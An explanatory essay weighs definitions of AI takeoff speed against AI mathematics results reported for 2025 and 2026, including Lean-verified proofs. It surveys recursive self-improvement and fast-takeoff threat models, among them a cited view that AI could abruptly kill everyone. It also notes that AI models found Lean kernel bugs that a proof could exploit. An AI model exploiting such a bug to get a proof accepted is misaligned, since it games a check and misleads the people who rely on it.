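# Whether AI's mathematics breakthroughs are evidence against slow-takeoff forecasts

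## What slow and fast takeoff mean

In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, along with the accompanying changes in the world. Forecasters disagree about how long it will last. Those who expect a slow takeoff, called gradualists, think AI will have large, visible effects on the world years before the most extreme ones. Those who expect a fast takeoff think AI will go from modest effects to overwhelming ability in a short time, with little warning. A slow takeoff would give governments and researchers time to try another remedy if the first one failed, whereas in a fast takeoff they would have only what they had prepared beforehand.

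Mathematics became part of the dispute between July 2025 and the end of 2026. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal scores at an olympiad for school pupils. By the end of 2026, AI had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Some people say that such rapid progress refutes the slow-takeoff forecasts. Whether it does depends on what the forecasters meant by "slow". One author has used the word to mean decades and another a few years, and it has been applied variously to growth in intelligence, growth in economic output and the pace of technology.

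### From an explosion to a clock

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later idea of a singularity to this passage. Researchers now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still.

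Nothing in Good's argument fixes a speed. Each machine might take an afternoon to design the next, or thirty years.

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, put a clock on the process in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's clock starts when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has today's information and tools to hand, and stops when a machine vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. A takeoff is fast if this takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Bostrom thought the slow case improbable, and gave the reason as a fraction:

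rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement. From then on, optimization power rises with the system's intelligence, and how intelligence grows depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling comes sooner than the last.

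Bostrom expected recalcitrance to hold steady or drop around human level, partly because a machine at that level could quickly read everything people have written, or move onto more hardware. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, records the objection that a project on its way to human-level AI would probably have used up such easy gains already. The development of language models supports this objection, since developers trained them on much of the internet well before the models could match experts.

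Bostrom's bands can also mislead readers of the current debate, because a takeoff of three or four years falls in his moderate band, but most current writers would call it slow. Hardly anyone now defends a takeoff lasting decades, so evidence against one does little to weaken the position of people now called gradualists.

### Christiano's rule about output

Gradualists mostly use a definition from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend). His 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" defines takeoff speed by growth in world economic output instead of by intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

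If output grows at a steady yearly rate *g* and doubles in *n* years, then (1 + *g*)ⁿ = 2, so *g* = 2^(1/*n*) − 1. A four-year doubling therefore requires about 19% growth a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. For the companion pair of eight and two years, the rates are about 9% and 41%. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, which would double it in about 23 years. So even Christiano's slow takeoff includes four years in which the world economy grows about six times as fast as it does today. Christiano guessed that AI good enough for 50% growth would precede AI good enough for 100% growth by years, rather than months or decades.

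AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* checked Christiano's rule against estimates of world output going back to prehistory. It found two apparent cases in which output doubled without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. One was between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, and the other, less certain because records are sparse, was between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the start of farming. The Industrial Revolution was slow by this rule, and a fast takeoff would be the first event of its kind in about five thousand years.

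Christiano expects slow takeoff because he thinks that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a somewhat worse one that is already worth a great deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of fast takeoff, disputed the step from "somewhat worse" to "nearly as useful" in a written exchange about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He pointed out that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the effect on the planet. Christiano had already answered in the essay that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers do select for it, so usefulness should rise more evenly. Yudkowsky took the human case as a sign that a small change in design can yield a large gain in generality, and thought AI developers might stumble on such a change too. Both expect weaker systems to come first,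 but they disagree about how much those systems will matter before the strong ones arrive.

Christiano also claimed that a slower takeoff means faster progress, which sounds like a paradox. If a fast and a slow takeoff reach superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task) on the same day, AI's effect on the world grows for years in the slow one but stays small in the fast one until shortly before that day, when it shoots up. AI therefore has a larger effect in the slow takeoff at every earlier date. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows this by laying one graph over the other. A gradualist thus expects more upheaval before superintelligence than a believer in fast takeoff does.

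Yudkowsky called this way of putting it disingenuous because it wrongly holds the date of superintelligence fixed. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so in his version of the graph the slow line starts to rise only a little before the fast one peaks, and reaches its own peak afterwards. Each is right about his own comparison, since slow takeoff puts large effects earlier relative to superintelligence but may put them at a later calendar date. The gradualists' view allows for impressive results before superintelligence, so anyone who cites such a result against them has to show that they expected it later than it came.

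The rule can confirm a slow takeoff early, but not a fast one. If world output completes a four-year doubling before anything more extreme happens, everyone will know that the gradualists were right. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI abruptly killed everyone, in which case output statistics would give no sign of a fast takeoff beforehand. Output can also lag behind ability for mundane reasons. Yudkowsky remarked that designing a vaccine already takes only a day, and bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time.

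### Technology and milestones

Partly because output is slow to reflect changes in AI, later writers have proposed other measures. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra offered one in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026). Her baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have advanced physical technology over the past twenty years or so, in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of all those people, and asks how many years of progress, at the old pace, these fields would make in each calendar year. A century of progress in six months would score 200, and an unchanged pace would score 1.

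On the fast view, Cotra writes, AI takes over AI research and within months improves its own software until it is unfathomably superhuman. Physical technology barely changes during that time, but afterwards AI needs only months, weeks or days for inventions that would have taken people centuries. The slow view also involves a feedback loop, but software alone cannot drive it. AI has to take over making chips, machines and everything else it depends on. That takes longer, and signs of it appear in the physical world before AI can entirely replace scientists, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra also describes people who expect no takeoff, a group the older vocabulary leaves out. They think AI that automates science will make research modestly faster or only stop it from stagnating. Many of them believe human-level AI is close, but Cotra suspects they often have a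 weaker kind of AI in mind, which makes the distance to superintelligence look longer.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, measures the distance between milestones in ability. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets out a ladder of them:

- An Automated Coder can replace the entire coding staff of an AI company.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the knack of choosing directions and experiments and of learning from the outcomes. It makes the company's human researchers obsolete.
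- A Superintelligent AI Researcher stands above the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median one.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work.
- An artificial superintelligence exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

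Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe the SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They describe a TED-AI as one that can automate all white-collar work.

The speed of takeoff is the time between two rungs of this ladder, most often from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. In the group's simulations, getting from the SAR to superintelligence takes as little as a few months, but in some runs progress fizzles, stalling until more computing power arrives. The model represents Good's loop with a single number, *b*. The research speed-up is how many times faster AI progress runs because AI helps with the research, and each doubling of it takes *b* times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes *T*, then *n* doublings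 take *T*(1 − *b*ⁿ)/(1 − *b*). If the first takes six months, ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take about 19 months when *b* = 0.7 and 13 years when *b* = 1.2.

Those two values come from the group's work. The model behind *AI 2027* had a *b* of about 0.7. If research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling in the median case of the December 2025 model would take 20% longer than the last, though doublings would get shorter in 38% of the simulations. Growth in computing power, which this calculation leaves out, would speed up progress in either case. So a modest change in one poorly known quantity separates a takeoff of a year or two from one of a decade or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's makers, wrote in 2025 that he trusted it less on takeoff speed than on dates.

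The length of a takeoff also depends on which milestones it is measured between. A takeoff timed from the Automated Coder is longer than the same takeoff timed from the SAR. Tom Davidson, who built an earlier quantitative model, started from even less capable AI. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* measures takeoff as the time from AI that could automate 20% of jobs to AI that could automate all of them, whether or not employers have adopted it.

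### When, how long and how smooth

Much of the confusion about takeoff comes from conflating timelines, speed and continuity. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, defines timelines as forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, speed as how quickly ability and impact grow after that, and continuity as whether the growth is smooth or comes in sudden jumps.

Timelines are the easiest to confuse with the rest. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, a forecast that the website Boys Who Cried AI lists among the failures. He was wrong about the date, but his predicted intelligence explosion remained untested because no such machine existed to start one. Likewise, if AI reaches some level ten years ahead of a gradualist's forecast, the gradualist was wrong about the date and may or may not be wrong about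 what comes next. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon. A timeline also has to specify which event it is forecasting. Mowshowitz lists half a dozen possibilities, including the time until an AI has certain abilities, until it affects the physical world, and until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

The arrival date of advanced AI may still be linked to takeoff speed, but forecasters disagree about the direction of the link. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if advanced AI comes soon than if it comes late. Kokotajlo has sketched a possible reason, which is that a longer wait leaves more computing power for the first capable system to use. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, however, early arrival goes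 with a fast takeoff, because the conditions that let automation speed up research before full automation also let it do so afterwards. Kokotajlo was unsure that the model had this right. Whether early arrival should make someone expect a faster or a slower takeoff therefore depends on which of these mechanisms they believe.

A break in trend is a jump well above what the earlier rate of progress on some measure would have produced. The same event can break the trend on one measure but not another, so whether progress is continuous depends on the measure chosen. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Yudkowsky's warning that progress can look gradual in hindsight, once people know which measure to graph, even if it didn't look gradual at the time.

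Progress can also be both smooth and very fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple example. Suppose AI can stand in for human workers, so that world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose also that AI output triples every year, human output grows at an ordinary 3% a year, and both are 100 in the year when they are equal.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year before |
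|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 89 | 1 | 90 | – |
| −3 | 92 | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| −2 | 94 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| −1 | 97 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 1 | 103 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

In the AI column, output triples every year. By Christiano's rule the takeoff is slow, because total output more than doubles over the four years to year 0 and only then doubles in a single year. Even so, AI goes from about 1% of the economy to half of it in four years. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, its growth would be just as smooth, but the takeoff would count as fast, because the economy would have grown by only about a quarter in the four years before its first one-year doubling. So knowing whether AI progress was smooth does not settle whether takeoff is slow.

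None of the definitions mentions theorems, so a proof by AI can count for or against a slow forecast only as a sign of something the definitions do measure. The table lists the evidence each definition would require. Davidson and the AI Futures Project set no cut-off between slow and fast, so their entries are approximate.

| Whose definition | What it measures | What would refute a slow forecast | What would refute a fast forecast |
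|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Machines designing better machines; no speed given | Nothing | Nothing |
| Bostrom (2014) | Time from human level to far beyond all humanity | The passage ends within years | The passage is still under way months after it began |
| Christiano (2018) | Doublings of world output | Output doubles in one year with no completed four-year doubling before it | A four-year doubling is complete before any one-year doubling |
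| Davidson | Time from AI that could do 20% of jobs to AI that could do all | The passage takes months | The passage takes many years |
| AI Futures Project (2025) | Time between milestones, such as SAR to superintelligence | Superintelligence follows the SAR within months | Years pass after the SAR, or progress stalls for lack of computing power |
| Cotra (2026) | Years of progress in physical technology per calendar year | Technology keeps its old pace until AI is superhuman, then advances by centuries within months | Technology speeds up visibly before AI can replace scientists, then takes years to transform the world |

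## What AI proved in mathematics from July 2025 to December 2026

### From the olympiad to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school pupils three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours each day. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems within those limits, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Each scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. The results decided a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

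Olympiad organisers pick problems with known solutions that a gifted teenager can find in hours, but open problems come with no such guarantee. Many of the first open problems that AI solved were small ones among the hundreds posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, solved one of Erdős's problems by asking ChatGPT.

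An internal OpenAI model resolved a better-known Erdős problem on 20 May 2026. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives somewhat more than *n* pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so the count never exceeds *n* to a power that approaches 1 as *n* grows. The model disproved this by finding arrangements in which the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, counts it as the first somewhat famous problem that a large language model resolved. Mathematicians checked the proof by reading it. One of them, Will Sawin, received it from OpenAI on a Friday night and had decided by Monday to write a paper improving on it, according to Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*.

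In July, results began to come from models that the public could use. The cycle double cover conjecture is the roughly 50-year-old claim that if a network stays connected when any one link is broken, one can pick closed loops in it that together use every link exactly twice. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that someone told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to spend at least eight hours on the conjecture, and that the model returned a proof after one hour.

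The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns polynomial maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. It says that if such a map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches volume near each point, is the same nonzero constant everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes it. On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample. Checking such a counterexample requires only calculating the determinant and showing that two inputs give the same output. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the result had been verified by the next morning.

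The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, as saying that the counterexample shows little except that there are a lot of polynomials, which machines can check more easily than people. This is a fair assessment of how much the counterexample explains, but a less convincing one of how hard it was to find, since mathematicians had not found it despite having computers for decades.

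### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite somewhere. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each problem. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that such a flow can blow up. The proof uses an outside force acting on the fluid, which the official problem allows.

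About 10,000 agents, copies of the model that each worked on part of the task, ran for 88 hours. They processed 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, or about 13 million per agent.

People had already done much of the work. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted progress that he and Alpöge had made on related equations. Their work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about the theory of computing. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning which method he and Alpöge were using. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied this. Either way, the 88 hours cover only the last part of a longer effort. Awan (2026) makes the same point in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*

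OpenAI supported its announcement with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Most of the major results that followed also came with Lean code, so how much readers can trust them depends largely on what a Lean check establishes.

### What a Lean check establishes

Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving that software is correct. Proofs in Lean are formal. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that a computer has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author, whether human or AI.

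Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) what people still have to ask about Lean code written by AI. There are four questions:

1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the theorem in words?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement, with no definition quietly altered?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

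The first needs human judgement most. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more, but Lean counts 0 among its natural numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false version as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any proof of it. Other statements are far harder to read. In October the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the list of basic building blocks for all finite symmetries. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

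Even compiling a formal proof can be difficult. Claude, working largely autonomously, took 11 days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s. The proof ran to 13 million lines. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at it, his own computer ran out of memory, and he would not vouch for any of it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

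On the fourth question, bugs in the kernel do occur. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short run of them in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an AI agent exploit one without being told to. The remedy is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different people, because such checkers are unlikely to share a bug.

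A Lean check also does not show whether an accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written proof, as summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The Lean code still proves the theorem, but people need to check the written argument separately. A Lean check does not show how a proof was found or how much help the AI had, either.

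### The October releases

On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of results at once. Accounts of the release give different totals because they count different things. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems, since one problem often took several papers. Quanta Magazine's figure of 377 results is close to the number of problems. Williams's figure of 706 "significant results" is far too high to be a count of problems, and is probably a count of papers from a different version of the collection, which OpenAI has kept revising.

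According to OpenAI, as cited by Leech and colleagues, the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and settle special cases of another 27%, so neither total is the number of problems solved. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, so Blumberg's complaint about the Jacobian conjecture does not apply to most of them.

The method used much less computing than the one behind Navier–Stokes. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. On those figures, the Navier–Stokes proof took at least 6,500 times as many tokens as an average October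 result.

One of the strongest results, on the Riemann zeta function, was produced outside the standard procedure and presumably took far more computing. The function's zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. Those still in question lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, where the real part (the horizontal coordinate) is between 0 and 1. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width inside this one. Another paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the computer-science part of the release, also lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answers to hard problems.

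The papers varied widely in how well they had been checked. About 45% came with some Lean code, but Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and it warned that some results without Lean code could have problems. Within days it had withdrawn three papers without Lean code because of a sign error and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues regard repairs on that scale as normal for research mathematics.

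Two more results came on 26 October. One concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI's model refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the proof came with a Lean check and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The new algorithms still take more than polynomial time, so P versus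 NP remains open.

The other result concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Nobody had shown that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time) until OpenAI released a computer-checked proof. Five outside experts examined and accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on. The proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has more than zero mass, and this was still open in late November.

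### The Riemann hypothesis

The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros in the strip lie on its centre line, where the real part is 1/2. This amounts to a claim about how evenly the primes are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a number *x*. October's result limits the error in that estimate to roughly *x*^(7/8), while Riemann's hypothesis would limit it to roughly *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10²⁴, ignoring smaller factors, these limits are 10²¹ and 10¹².

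In August, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reported that Claude failed, but that it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the line.

By his own account, Alpöge chose the direction. He started from a version of the problem, solved in the twentieth century, in which polynomials over a finite number system replace whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov had found an elementary way to handle important cases of it by building a polynomial that vanishes many times over at each point he wanted to count. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so the more often it vanishes at each point, the fewer points there can be. This method is hard to carry over to whole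 numbers because it uses derivatives to detect repeated zeros, and a whole number has no obvious derivative.

Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a real setting that resembled it. Claude then did much of the work that he could not. Alpöge singles out Claude's suggestion to link together a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another, so that each link serves the same purpose as one more repeated zero. For a sum over numbers up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of length √*X*. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and he admits that he has not mastered some of the mathematics in the proof. The earliest step in his timeline dates from 6 October, though he and Claude had been working together for months.

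This makes the proof hard to classify. Claude supplied ideas at the hardest point, so it did more than carry out routine steps for a mathematician. But it did not work almost alone on a famous question, as AI did for most of the October results. No one knows how Claude would have done with a less expert partner.

Alpöge published no paper, only some 17 million lines of Lean. Williams thinks that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, taking Buzzard's four questions in turn:

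- **The statement.** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll describe the work behind it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Nobody could have bent it to fit the proof.
- **The compiling.** Dozens of people compiled the library and got the same exported proof.
- **The match.** Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem proved is Mathlib's.
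- **The kernel.** Lean's own kernel and several other checkers accepted the proof. Two of them, including one that Breitner had only just written, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the first day's checks. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without error and that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. The export was about 62 gigabytes, and Breitner's checker processed it in a little over three minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool made by Alpöge's employer, but this matters less because many others have repeated them. The same code proves the corresponding statement for the Dirichlet L-functions, which are closely related to the zeta function and describe primes in sequences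 such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't yet have a readable explanation of why. When Alpöge had the argument written out in ordinary mathematical language, it came to more than 250,000 pages, which he judged unfit to post. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Alpöge expects others to simplify it greatly and soon, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years. On 25 November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) still listed a definitive exposition among the things missing.

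The formal check made Alpöge's proof certain within a day, although almost nobody could follow it. Ravi Vakil, of Stanford, posted a second proof the day Alpöge's proof appeared, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Readers could follow this draft but could not be sure it was correct. Another mathematician had been reading it for months, and about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

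### VP versus VNP and the four-dimensional sphere

Proofs on VP versus VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979, also appeared in November. The problem concerns the permanent, which is computed from a square table of numbers in the same way as the determinant but without the minus signs. Determinants are easy to compute, and Valiant asked whether the permanent can also be computed by a short sequence of additions and multiplications alone. The October release had included a step toward an answer, a proof that writing the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* table as a determinant requires a table whose side grows at least as fast as *n*³.

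On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Topologists treat two spaces as the same if one can be stretched into the other without tearing. A stricter standard also forbids creases, so that calculus works the same way in both. The conjecture was that any four-dimensional space matching the sphere by the looser standard also matches it by the stricter one. OpenAI's six papers construct "exotic" spheres that match it only by the looser standard. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) reports that Lean code proves the main result.

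| Date | Result | AI system | What people contributed | Effort, where known | How checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Five of six olympiad problems solved | Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Set the problems | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Human graders |
| 20 May 2026 | Erdős's unit distance conjecture false | Internal OpenAI model | Sawin improved the result | | Mathematicians' reading |
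| 19 July | Jacobian conjecture false | Claude Fable 5 | Alpöge put the problem to it | | Direct calculation |
| September | Navier–Stokes flows can blow up | Internal OpenAI model | Earlier research on the method | 10,000 agents, 130 billion tokens, 88 hours | Lean |
| 6 October | 722 papers on 372 problems | Internal OpenAI model | Chose the problems | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | Lean for under half |
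| 26 October | Exponential Time Hypothesis false | Internal OpenAI model; separately, internal Claude model | None in Claude's core algorithm | | Lean; simpler proofs later |
| 26 October | Yang–Mills theory well defined | OpenAI | Earlier research it builds on | | By computer, and by five experts |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis true | Claude | Alpöge set the direction | Months of joint work | Lean and several separate checkers |
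| 4 December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture false | Internal OpenAI model | | | Lean for the main result |

### What the record leaves out

Companies rarely report failed attempts. Anthropic published its August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, but that attempt had produced a valuable by-product. OpenAI disclosed more than companies usually do about its October results, including that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore made publishable progress on about 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, so the rate seems to depend heavily on which problems are chosen, among other things. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, then counting the failures, each October problem with a published result cost about eleven times what the average suggests.

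Outsiders cannot rerun most of this work. OpenAI had not released the model behind the October papers, and it published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with condensed summaries of the model's reasoning. The cycle double cover proof is an exception, because it came from a public model and a known prompt.

The companies and their staff also chose most of the problems. OpenAI picked the 4,000, and Alpöge had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. Leech and colleagues note that the October proofs include 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI models drew up that ranking. Nobody has had outsiders choose a random sample of open problems beforehand, given it to these systems, and published every outcome.

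## What each side predicted before the results

Because the problems were chosen in this way, the list of what AI proved is a poor guide to what anyone should have expected. Predictions made beforehand are a better guide, because forecasters could not fit them to the results. In the autumn of 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for an observation that would distinguish their views. The clearest one they found was how well AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

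### The discussions of 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano held their first session on 14 September 2021, and MIRI (2021), a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published the transcript on 22 November. In later sessions, Christiano let Yudkowsky choose the topic and offered to bet on almost anything, including benchmark scores, engineers' wages, the size of industries and the economic value of language models. Yudkowsky mostly declined, saying that he knew little about the years before AI transforms or ends the world. If asked to forecast a measure three years ahead, both men would extend its trend and give much the same number.

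Yudkowsky and Christiano differed over how far to trust trends in general. Yudkowsky expected occasional jumps far above trend, but he couldn't say where. He admitted that in 2015 he could not have picked out the board game Go in advance. He would have had to bet on many trends, and he wanted Christiano to offer him long odds on a jump in any of them. Christiano also expected some trends to break, and he was willing to bet on how many if anyone could find a way to count them.

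Christiano found this frustrating. Yudkowsky kept telling him that reality surprises people who reason like him, and Christiano thought that if this were true, Yudkowsky should be able to win bets against him now. Yudkowsky responded by repeating his warning about hindsight. Both complaints are fair. But the two never agreed on how many jumps would count against Christiano's view, or how few would count against Yudkowsky's, so a jump in mathematics cannot settle their disagreement.

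Yudkowsky and Christiano tested the argument on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky did not recall anyone in the field saying a year earlier that the top players were about to lose. He had accepted skilled forecasters' estimate that the program had a 20% chance of beating Lee. Christiano answered with a 2014 graph showing that Go programs had improved steadily since 1980. He put the rate at about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. DeepMind rated a later version of its program some 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which at that rate is 16 years of progress in about five. After adjusting for extra hardware and for ratings inflated by self-play, Christiano estimated that the program was seven to ten years ahead of the trend.

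Christiano conceded that this was a large break in trend but denied that it hurt his view, since few people had worked on Go and little money depended on it. He argued that big jumps happen in neglected fields and become rarer as a technology grows important and attracts investment. He expected AI to develop as semiconductors, cars and solar panels had, and accused Yudkowsky of expecting it to develop like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky said that the Wright brothers' aeroplane was just as good an example. Christiano answered that the aeroplane had to get much better before it mattered, and by then aviation was an industry.

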